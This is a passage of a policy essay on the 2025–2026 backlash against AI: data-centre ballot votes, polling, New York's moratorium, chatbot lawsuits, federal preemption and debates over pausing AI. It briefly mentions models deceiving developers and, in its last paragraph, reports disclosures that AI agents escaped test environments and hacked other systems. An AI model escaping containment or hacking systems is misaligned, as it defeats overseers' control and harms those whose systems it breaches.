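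Some restrictions also change who has a reason to support or oppose them. Illinois gave lawyers a reason to defend its law. German companies began dismantling their reactors, so a repeal would no longer restore what they had lost. Patashnik found something similar with airline deregulation. The New Orleans ban had no such effect. The state police kept their software and detectives kept their contacts, so face searches could resume as soon as the council allowed them.

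Minneapolis is an exception to much of this, because its ban still stands even though its police had been using facial recognition before it passed. The killing of George Floyd may have weakened the police politically for longer than the New Orleans revelation did.

The groups that would benefit from a restricted technology can also become more powerful. Utilities had no use for new American reactors in the 1980s, but the growth of data centres has given governors and technology companies a reason to want them. A moratorium on reactors that has lasted fifty years may therefore not last another ten.

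### Technologies that spread despite opposition

Nine restrictions make a small sample, and a biased one, because they come from technologies that people opposed strongly enough to change the law. Many other technologies met opposition and spread anyway:

- Religious leaders and some scientists objected to in vitro fertilisation before the birth of the first baby in 1978. Doctors have since used it to conceive more than ten million children.
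- In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The council allowed them under safety rules the next year, and the city became a centre of the biotechnology industry.
- In 2020 arsonists in Britain attacked dozens of phone masts because of a rumour that 5G networks spread Covid. Phone companies built the networks anyway.

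All three technologies were unfamiliar, and many people dreaded them, but each also had patients, universities or customers who wanted it. That fits the idea that beneficiaries matter, but these examples are as hand-picked as the nine in the table. A fair test would need a random sample of technologies that met opposition, which would be hard to assemble because unsuccessful campaigns tend to leave few records.

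A restriction can last for generations and still fail, as those on margarine did. American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886, and many states banned margarine coloured yellow to look like butter. Congress repealed its taxes in 1950, but Wisconsin, a dairy state, kept its ban until 1967. The restrictions lasted while an organised group profited from them, and ended once shoppers who wanted cheap yellow margarine outnumbered the farmers.

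A restriction can also keep a technology from becoming useful to the people who might otherwise object. GM crops now seem to offer northern European farmers little, which helps to explain why so few of them object to the restrictions. Once it was clear that governments would not approve new crops, seed companies had hardly any reason to develop ones that suited those farmers.

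## What is the backlash against AI about, and what has it restricted so far?

In 2026 American voters restricted data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services, far more often than lawmakers restricted AI itself. By early December, towns and counties had voted on 49 data-centre measures, and the side that wanted limits had won 46 of them. Yet in polls about AI, more Americans worry about losing jobs than about electricity.

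### Many people dislike AI, but few vote on it

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Half said more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% said more excited and 38% felt both equally. The mood doesn't seem to have improved since, judging by the title of an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

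People also favour caution when a question mentions its downside. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping safety rules, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible. Some 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed, although respondents gave up nothing by choosing caution in a poll.

In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about several worries in one poll, so its figures are the easiest to compare. For worries about powerful companies and loss of control, the table adds a Pew survey of 5,410 adults from August 2024 and a YouGov poll from June 2025.

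| Worry | Answer that comes closest to it | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI will put too many people out of work permanently | 71% | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Children | People will give up human relationships for AI companions | 66% | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Electricity | AI uses a worrying amount of energy | 61% | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Concentrated power | Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | Pew |
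| Loss of control | AI could cause the end of the human race | 43% | YouGov |

This ranking is rough because the question about companions wasn't specifically about children, and distrust of companies is only part of the worry about concentrated power. It also depends on which worries pollsters choose to ask about. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the most common worry was political chaos, at 77%. When Pew let people explain in their own words why they thought AI was risky, the most common answer was that it would weaken human skills and relationships.

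Few people seem to choose a candidate because of AI. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned AI. Data centres were an issue in several state elections that November, but Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls showed whether they affected votes.

The 2026 midterm elections don't settle the matter either. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, lists winning candidates who campaigned against data centres, including the next governors of Georgia and Maine, who both want to pause construction. A network of political groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions of dollars with little success. But most of the winners she names are Democrats, who gained more than 260 seats in state legislatures that day and would probably have won many of these races anyway. Ruddock also warns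 that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

Georgia's Public Service Commission is better evidence, because its main job is to regulate utilities. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, after a campaign about electricity bills and data centres. They won a third in 2026, which gave them control for the first time in decades. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that candidates in several states have blamed their defeats on their support for data centres.

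### Forty-one votes in one day

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose the more restrictive side in 40. The table groups the measures listed in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Ban large ones, or nearly all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Passed |
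| Impose a six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Allow data centres on certain land, or endorse terms for one | 6 | Failed |
| Require extra review of large projects | 1 | Failed |

So 17 of the 41 votes produced bans, and nine had no legal force. Some of the bans are also partial. In Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio, they apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). These towns can still accept smaller ones, though a data centre running at 25 megawatts all year would use about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes.

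The published totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which matches Bonatesta's figure for 3 November. The Telegraph reported 47 referendums "this week", in an article that nuclear-news' *America’s AI backlash will change the world* (2026) reprinted. But 47 was the total for the year up to mid-November, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*:

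41 on 3 November + 6 earlier in the year = 47

Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a third figure, 45, from Fortune. It doesn't match the figure for either period, and Fortune may have used a different rule to separate measures about data centres from those about development in general.

The places that voted were not a random sample, so the 40 wins out of 41 are weak evidence of national opinion. Citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures scheduled by September on the ballot (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*), so most of the votes were in places where opponents had already organised. Towns that welcomed data centres had little reason to hold a vote.

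Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures. Opposition there extends beyond the towns that voted, since 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres in a Bowling Green State University poll that October. Campaigners had proposed a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, for which they needed 413,488 signatures by July, according to MultiState. The proposal never reached voters, as all 47 measures were local.

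Conserve Ohio, a campaign group with supporters in both parties, backed limits in the charters of ten cities and villages, and voters approved all ten. A charter is a city's constitution, and in Ohio only voters can amend it. An Ohio council that wanted to repeal the limits would therefore have to win another referendum, whereas San Francisco's supervisors could repeal their facial recognition ban without one. Ohio's legislature may still try to override the limits, as more than a dozen states did with local rules on GM seeds.

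### What Harwood and Clarksville voted for

The industry's only win on 3 November was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800 people, where voters rejected a proposal by 325 to 105. The proposal would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written reasons before the city approved a large industrial project of any kind, but it would not have banned such projects, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

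The developer Applied Digital was already building a data centre there with a planned capacity of 280 megawatts, enough to power about 230,000 homes. Greenwood and a campaigner for the measure both say it would have applied only to future projects, although the Telegraph suggested that it might have affected this one. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because he thought the reviews would cost too much for such a small city.

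The project became public in August 2025 and the council approved it the next month, which left residents feeling "blindsided". Supporters of the measure blame the campaign against it. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the local chamber of commerce later helped pay for mailers against the measure. Michael Swartz, one of the measure's organisers, said the ballot summary made the proposal sound so burdensome that he might have voted against it himself.

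The industry won again on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let the local government issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre under construction, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. They voted on two financing measures, not on whether the data centre should exist.

In both towns, builders were already at work and some residents presumably had jobs or tax revenue to lose. That fits the earlier pattern that restrictions fare badly where somebody already benefits from the technology. But two towns are a small sample, and there are counterexamples. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, although one project was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where construction had begun, 66% of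 voters chose in April to require public approval for tax incentives.

Two more towns were due to vote in December. Hollis, Maine, was considering a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, was considering a ban on data centres of 25 megawatts or more.

### New York pauses and Maine's governor refuses

New York is the only state with a data centre moratorium. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state to stop issuing environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that the pause would last up to a year, but *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), by the law firm Foley, points out that the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities,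 so a slow study would prolong it.

Under the order, developers whose applications were already complete can carry on, and towns can still issue local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. Data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt. The order is also narrower than a bill lawmakers had been considering, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The governor can revoke the order without the legislature's approval, which makes it one of the easiest restrictions to undo.

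Maine nearly acted first. In April its legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because lawmakers would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centres. Hannah Pingree, who will succeed Mills, supports a pause, so the bill may well return.

Elsewhere, legislators have proposed far more than they have passed. By July they had proposed restrictions on new data centres in fourteen states, and Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* counts more than 300 bills of all kinds about data centres.

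### Are the complaints about water, power and bills true?

The complaint about water is weak nationally but can be right locally. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, mostly for cooling. That is roughly 48 million gallons a day, in a country that takes about 322 billion gallons a day from its rivers, lakes and wells:

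48 million ÷ 322 billion ≈ 0.015%

Power plants supplying the data centres with electricity consumed about twelve times as much water as the centres did directly, but the combined total was still far below what farms use. Each town, however, depends on its own supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. The city went to court to keep that figure from a newspaper, which gave residents good reason to distrust reassurances about water use.

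Electricity is a bigger problem. The same laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Demand can grow much faster in one region than in the country as a whole. In New York, projects needing nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the grid in May 2026, and projects that joined the queue in 2025 accounted for more than 8 of those gigawatts. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so much of that demand will probably never appear.

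Whether data centres raise other people's bills depends on where those people live. The clearest evidence that they do comes from PJM, the grid operator for all of Ohio and all or part of twelve other states. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. In the auction for the year from June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost, or 63%, to existing and expected data centres. Divided among the region's 67 million people, that comes to

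$9.3 billion ÷ 67 million ≈ $139 each

for the year, although businesses pay part of it.

The best evidence on the other side is a 2025 study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy. They found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Much of a bill goes to wires and other fixed costs, which a large new customer helps pay. PJM's auction suggests that new demand lowers prices only while a region has spare power, and raises them once supply runs short. Ohio's voters were therefore probably right about their bills, but voters in a state with plenty of spare capacity might be wrong about theirs.

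However, a town's ban does very little about electricity bills. Everyone in a grid region shares the cost of scarce power, so a town that turns away a data centre still pays if the developer builds it in the next county. A ban works much better against noise, traffic and the loss of farmland, because those stay near the building.

Regulators can deal with costs more directly. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission ordered new data centres above 25 megawatts in one large utility's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for power lines that a data centre's owner requested but didn't need, though it doesn't lower prices in PJM's auctions.

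Towns that refuse data centres also give up revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and they provide over a third of the county's general revenue. A finished data centre provides few permanent jobs for its size.

### Chatbots, fake nudes and a march in London

Worries about children have led to more law on AI itself than worries about jobs. Several teenagers killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, and their parents sued the companies. California then passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and must remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Illinois's biometric law has a similar provision, which gave lawyers a reason to defend it.

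State attorneys general are using older consumer laws for the same purpose. Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. The suits could lead OpenAI to change its products without a new law, but no court has ruled on them yet.

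In Europe, the trigger was a scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around New Year 2026, users were getting it to undress women and children in photographs. The EU banned AI "nudification" apps that summer, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Like a ban on live face scanning, it forbids one use and leaves the underlying technology alone. The ban was easy to pass because hardly anyone was willing to defend these apps in public.

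Street protests against AI have been small compared with those against nuclear power. On 28 February 2026 a few hundred people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, whereas about 28,000 went to Wyhl in 1975 to oppose a single reactor. The organisers of the London march included Pause AI, which wants governments to stop the development of more powerful systems. Fear of losing control of AI has produced committed activists, but so far it has drawn fewer people to protests and changed fewer laws than anger about electricity bills.

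### Who gets to regulate AI?

Most of these American restrictions are state or local, so the industry has a strong interest in a federal law that overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Technology companies argued that they could not follow fifty sets of rules. Many Republican governors and attorneys general objected, as did child-safety campaigners, and on 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

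That margin overstates the opposition. Several senators had tried to negotiate a shorter version, and once the compromise collapsed, senators had little reason to vote for a measure that was bound to fail. That autumn, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel state laws by decree, so the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome, and called for a bill that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and most of those on data centres. The backlash has been strongest on those two subjects, and the administration may have concluded that it could not win on them.

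The dispute was still going on in October 2026, when Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws. After safety campaigners complained, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web. For now, states can still pass AI laws, though companies and the federal government can challenge them in court.

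### Are data centres a proxy target?

The data-centre votes may be a proxy for opposition to AI. An Ohio resident who fears for her job cannot vote on what OpenAI builds, but she can vote on a data centre near her town. The timing fits this explanation, since companies had run data centres for decades without much protest and Ohio already had more than 200 of them. Some of the votes fit it too. Ruddock reports that some Ohio towns acted before anyone had proposed a project there, and five places banned data centres outright instead of setting conditions on noise or water.

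The other reading is that residents oppose data centres for the reasons they give. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists their concerns as electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental campaigners had been fighting for years before the midterms. The timing also fits this reading, because the new data centres are many times larger than most of the old ones.

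The wording of the measures favours the second reading. A town's 25-megawatt limit still allows a small data centre to run AI all day. In Grove City, Ohio, developers now need voters' approval for any project that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day, whatever its purpose. People who wanted to stop AI would have little reason to write a law like that, although campaigners may have chosen neutral wording because it was easier to defend in court.

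Resentment of powerful companies doesn't fit either reading neatly. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of about $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans were hearing there was no money for their schools. "Data centers felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down," he said. His complaint is about bills and taxes, but also about who gains from AI and who pays for it.

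Most opponents of data centres probably do object to the local effects, and dislike of AI makes them less willing to put up with the nuisance. Residents might accept noise and higher bills for a hospital, but they benefit no more from a data centre next door than from one a thousand miles away, much as European shoppers got nothing from GM soya. A survey could test this by describing the same data centre to two groups, telling one that it would run AI and the other that it would store hospital records. If both groups opposed it equally, that would be evidence against the idea that dislike of AI adds to the opposition.

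The first protesters' motives may matter less than they seem to. The wine growers of Wyhl opposed a nuclear plant because they worried that its steam would harm their grapes, yet their protest inspired a movement that eventually closed every reactor in Germany.

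## How could a backlash shape the governance of advanced AI?

A town that bans data centres cannot control the AI that companies train elsewhere. But public anger could lead to laws on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them. The histories of facial recognition, GM crops and nuclear power suggest five ways this could happen.

### Five paths from public anger to law

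| Path | Precedent | What would produce it | AI risks it reaches | AI risks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on local siting | California's reactor moratorium | Visible local costs and local control of land | Noise, water use, some electricity costs | How models behave and who controls them |
| Bans on visible uses | City bans on facial recognition | A scandal about a use that few people defend | The named use, such as fake nudes | Uses inside companies that the public never sees |
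| Approval rules that tighten after incidents | American reactor licensing | A serious incident when a regulator already exists | Dangerous abilities and loss of control, if the rules cover training | Developers abroad or too small for the rules |
| Liability | Illinois's biometric law | Identifiable victims with a right to sue | Harm to individual users | Disasters too large for any company to pay for |
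| A weak national law that preempts local ones | The federal GM labelling law | State laws that differ and raise companies' costs | Whatever the companies will accept | Whatever stricter state laws would have covered |

The first two paths are the easiest to start, because a council or a single scandal can be enough. They are also the least likely to address the dangers specific to advanced AI, because a model could deceive its developers or help someone design a virus without anyone outside the company noticing.

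Approval rules could address those dangers, but only once there is a regulator to enforce them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could demand changes at every American plant after Three Mile Island because it already licensed them all. No American agency licenses AI models, so after a similar accident with AI, Congress would first have to create one. Approval also costs money, which favoured the largest seed companies when GM crops were regulated. Strict licensing could likewise make AI safer but leave fewer companies controlling it.

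Liability works best for harms like those in the chatbot lawsuits, where a family can name the victim and the product. It deters less when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth, since a bankrupt company can't pay the rest. Congress faced this problem with nuclear reactors in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the worst accident, and it capped what reactor owners would have to pay.

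The fifth path depends on the others, because companies want a national law most when states have passed laws they dislike. Vermont's law requiring labels on GM food led to a weaker federal law in this way. A federal law could also be stronger than the state laws it replaces, but companies would then have less reason to ask for it.

### What happens when a state halts new data centres?

New York's pause on permits for new hyperscale data centers is the closest real example. It doesn't affect existing facilities or permits, according to EC&M's *New York Imposes First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The pause therefore won't lower electricity bills, though it may slow their rise.

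How much more slowly depends on the grid. New York has its own grid operator, so most of the benefit of lower demand should stay in the state. A state inside PJM, the grid region that includes Ohio, would gain much less. PJM's July 2026 auction bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity for the year from June 2028, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland*. The price was $325 per megawatt per day, as Axios' *AI continues to pressure power prices* (2026) reported:

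138,318 × $325 × 365 ≈ $16.4 billion

The region's independent monitor attributed $6.3 billion of this, or 38%, to data centres. Conduit Street's *Data Center Demand Drives Higher PJM Capacity Costs* (2026) puts the total over the last four auctions at about $29.4 billion. Customers across the region share these costs.

Suppose that one state has a tenth of PJM's 67 million people, and that new data centres there would account for a tenth of the $6.3 billion. If the state halts them, the developers give up and costs fall in proportion, its residents get a tenth of the saving:

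$6.3 billion × 0.1 × 0.1 = $63 million

That is about $9 per person for the year. If the developers build elsewhere in PJM instead, the saving is roughly zero.

It isn't clear that a halt would save customers money outside PJM. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates and the Role of Data* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found rates rose slightly on average after some counties got their first data centre. E3 thinks the question needs more research. RAP's *Ratepayer Protection Reality Part 1* finds strong evidence of higher household costs in the parts of PJM where customers pay market prices for power. It also notes that large data centres rarely add to the cost of local wires, because they connect directly to the high-voltage network.

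New York's other plans may affect electricity bills more than the pause does. *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (Brown, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul also ordered a proceeding to make data centres pay more for their energy or supply their own. State legislators want to go further. In June they passed a bill with its own one-year moratorium, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). The bill would also require large data centres to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and it might affect existing ones that use a lot of water for cooling (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact*). *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026)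 reports that a bill was on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December, and this seems to be the same one.

Most of the blocked computing would probably go to other states or abroad. A company doesn't need to be near its users to train a model, and developers often apply to build in several places. Some services need a fast local connection, but that is a poor reason to build a giant training centre in New York.

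Training of the largest models would therefore hardly slow down. A halt in many states at once could slow it, but better software would make up for some of the lost computing. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. That estimate comes from programs that recognise images and is very uncertain. If it held for the largest models, and halts left developers with a share s of the computing they would have had, software would close the gap in 9 × log₂(1/s) months:

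| Computing lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | about six weeks |
| 50% | nine months |
| 75% | eighteen months |

These estimates of the delay are probably too low, since researchers also need computing power to improve the software. But they suggest that a few states can't do much to slow AI, while a halt in most of the places that could host data centres might delay it by a year or two.

Models already in use inside companies would be unaffected. An Albany insurer could keep using AI to assess claims, and an AI developer could keep using its best unreleased model for research. If computing power became scarce, developers might reserve more of it for their own research and sell less to the public, which would make the riskiest work harder to see.

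Hochul doesn't seem to be trying to restrain AI itself. Data Center Watch notes that she has promoted its use in state government while pausing new data centers.

### Could regulation stop AI as it stopped reactors?

Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 essay for AI Impacts, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, uses the example of American nuclear power. In 1978 hardly anyone would have believed that no plant begun after that year would be finished until 2023. Heninger argues that an ordinary regulator kept tightening its rules until new reactors were no longer profitable. The rest of the economy kept growing, and enforcing the result did not require a dictatorship.

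Heninger thinks the same could happen to AI. Innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people and capital, and when regulation destroys one, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Countries can also apply their laws to researchers who move abroad. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes so many chips that governments could track them. He adds that it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop other countries from copying it. His other examples of research that has been held back include experiments on cooling the climate and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

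Heninger overstates regulation's role in the decline of nuclear power. Orders for American reactors collapsed before Three Mile Island, largely because demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The rules helped keep a shrinking industry small, which isn't good evidence that regulation could stop an industry whose customers want more than it can supply.

He was partly answering two essays from earlier that year. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, distinguishes an ideal pause from the one that governments would adopt. She expects a real pause to leave out some countries, and some researchers to move to those countries or work remotely for laboratories there. She also expects companies at home to look for loopholes in the definition of a restricted model, and safety researchers to suffer because they could test their ideas only on older models.

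Her other objection concerns chips. Most proposals for a pause would let companies go on improving them. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows sixteenfold in ten:

2^(10 ÷ 2.5) = 16

If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train far more powerful models almost immediately. She fears such a jump would leave too little time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Lifting the pause gradually would reduce the problem, but she expects the decision to become a culture war with little connection to safety.

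Barnett also opposes a long pause, but he put the chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning, or regulate it so strictly that nobody builds it. They could also keep extending a temporary pause. His precedent for this is Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after Fukushima. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, so a pause that required proof might never end. California's reactor moratorium is a better precedent for such a pause, because it stays in force until there is a waste site, and none exists. Germany already had a phase-out law to return to.

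But Barnett doubts that a pause could last. Governments all want to tax capital, yet they have failed to get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke a pause on AI could gain far more than a tax haven does. Enforcement would also get harder as training got cheaper. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, and the price of computing halved every two to three years, the price would return to its original level in about seven to ten years. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain.

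The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to Heninger, Barnett has argued that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years but not for 1,000. Most of Heninger's examples also lasted about 50 years, which is a very long time for anyone deciding what to do this decade. It is harder to tell whether the main countries would regulate AI at all. Nuclear power is a poor guide to this, because a country could give up reactors without fearing that a neighbour that kept them would dominate it.

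### Is AI more like GM crops?

Europe's protests against GM crops look like a more encouraging precedent for people who want a pause. They succeeded without a disaster or very large crowds. Activists also made research harder by destroying test fields. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the new restrictions alone gave companies enough reason to leave.

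The AI industry could now easily outspend Monsanto many times over, although its money achieved little in the midterms. In 2023 one could still argue that AI's opponents faced a lobby no stronger than the one that lost in Europe, because AI companies did not seem to be matching the rate at which American biotechnology companies had spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. But in August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups, with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic's value also rose from around $5 billion in 2023 to about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

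The other, discouraging premise was that hardly any politician in power supported a pause on AI, whereas Europe's GM campaigners had Green parties in government. That has only partly changed. New York's governor and legislature have backed a pause on data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national one in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. But most of these allies want to stop data centres from being built, and a politician who has promised lower electricity bills can keep that promise without ever voting on how companies train models.

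The comparison with the GM campaign still offers campaigners some encouragement, because stopping the training of more powerful models would not take away the ones people already use, and voters rarely miss a product that doesn't exist yet. But people tend to study protests that worked, so even a close match with the GM campaign would be weak evidence that a campaign against AI would succeed.

### Users, rival states and copies

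More than a billion people use AI. European shoppers could avoid GM soya without giving anything up, but a ban on chatbots would take away something many people use every day. Such wide use makes broad bans on existing AI less likely to last, and probably less likely to pass. It gives less protection to the next generation of models, which has no users yet.

Rivalry between states affects the companies' most advanced work. Governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, and American politicians who oppose limits can point to China. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are only months behind the leading American ones. Heninger's claim that innovation seldom moves when one cluster closes is therefore hard to apply to AI, which already has strong clusters in two rival countries. But two governments that both feared losing control of AI would have a reason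 to make a deal and few companies to watch.

Germany's nuclear phase-out became harder to reverse each month as workers took the reactors apart. A pause on AI wouldn't become harder to reverse in this way, because someone can store a trained model on a disk and switch it on again years later. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, a government can punish people for using it but can't get all the copies back, so a law that applies before training or release can prevent things that a later ban can't.

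### Would a backlash help or do harm?

One view is that politicians regulate new technologies only when the public forces them to. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a cycle in which promoters advertise the benefits, problems accumulate, voters demand action and governments respond. It finds the same cycle in the histories of cars, television and the internet.

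The threat of a ban can produce workable rules, as it did for genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Biologists had written safety guidelines for combining DNA from different species, with little input from outsiders. In 1976 the city threatened a complete ban unless they agreed on rules its council could accept. A citizens' board met in public twice a week that autumn, and the city ended up with regular laboratory inspections and a biohazards committee, which went beyond the federal requirements. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* concludes from this and other cases that self-policing is never enough. Cambridge had an advantage that may not carry over to AI, since Harvard and MIT could hardly move to another city.

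The opposing view is that the backlash will be too crude to produce careful rules. *Artificial Debates*, a 2026 essay, expects a populist party to organise it around a demand to ban AI. A radical slogan spreads more easily than a plan for regulation, many voters are already worried, and anyone who defends AI will look like a friend of unpopular companies. The essay points out that the United States once banned alcohol even though many people liked it. Americans repealed that ban after thirteen years, even though doing so required a constitutional amendment.

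Another risk is that protesters never agree on what they want. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* describes the London march in February 2026, where the protesters included illustrators who feared for their work, people worried about water and a computing graduate worried about human extinction. All of them could support slowing AI down. But politicians can satisfy part of such a coalition with a small concession, such as a rule about water, and leave the rest with fewer allies.

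### The frontier proposals of 2026

The main serious safety proposals of 2026 came from inside the AI industry, which suggests that public anger did not produce them. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors.

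Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This last rule is unusual because it covers models the public never sees, which no data-centre ban does. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. The history of GM seeds makes that worry reasonable, but it is a reason to make the rules affordable for small companies, not for having no rules.

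Anthropic's own draft bill, which had leaked a month earlier, was much weaker. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety campaigners said the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Their complaints led Anthropic to promise to rewrite the part on state laws. But the campaigners were a few specialists who had read the bill, and voters angry about electricity prices probably never heard of it.

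Europe has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could leave the Commission without authority over such tests.

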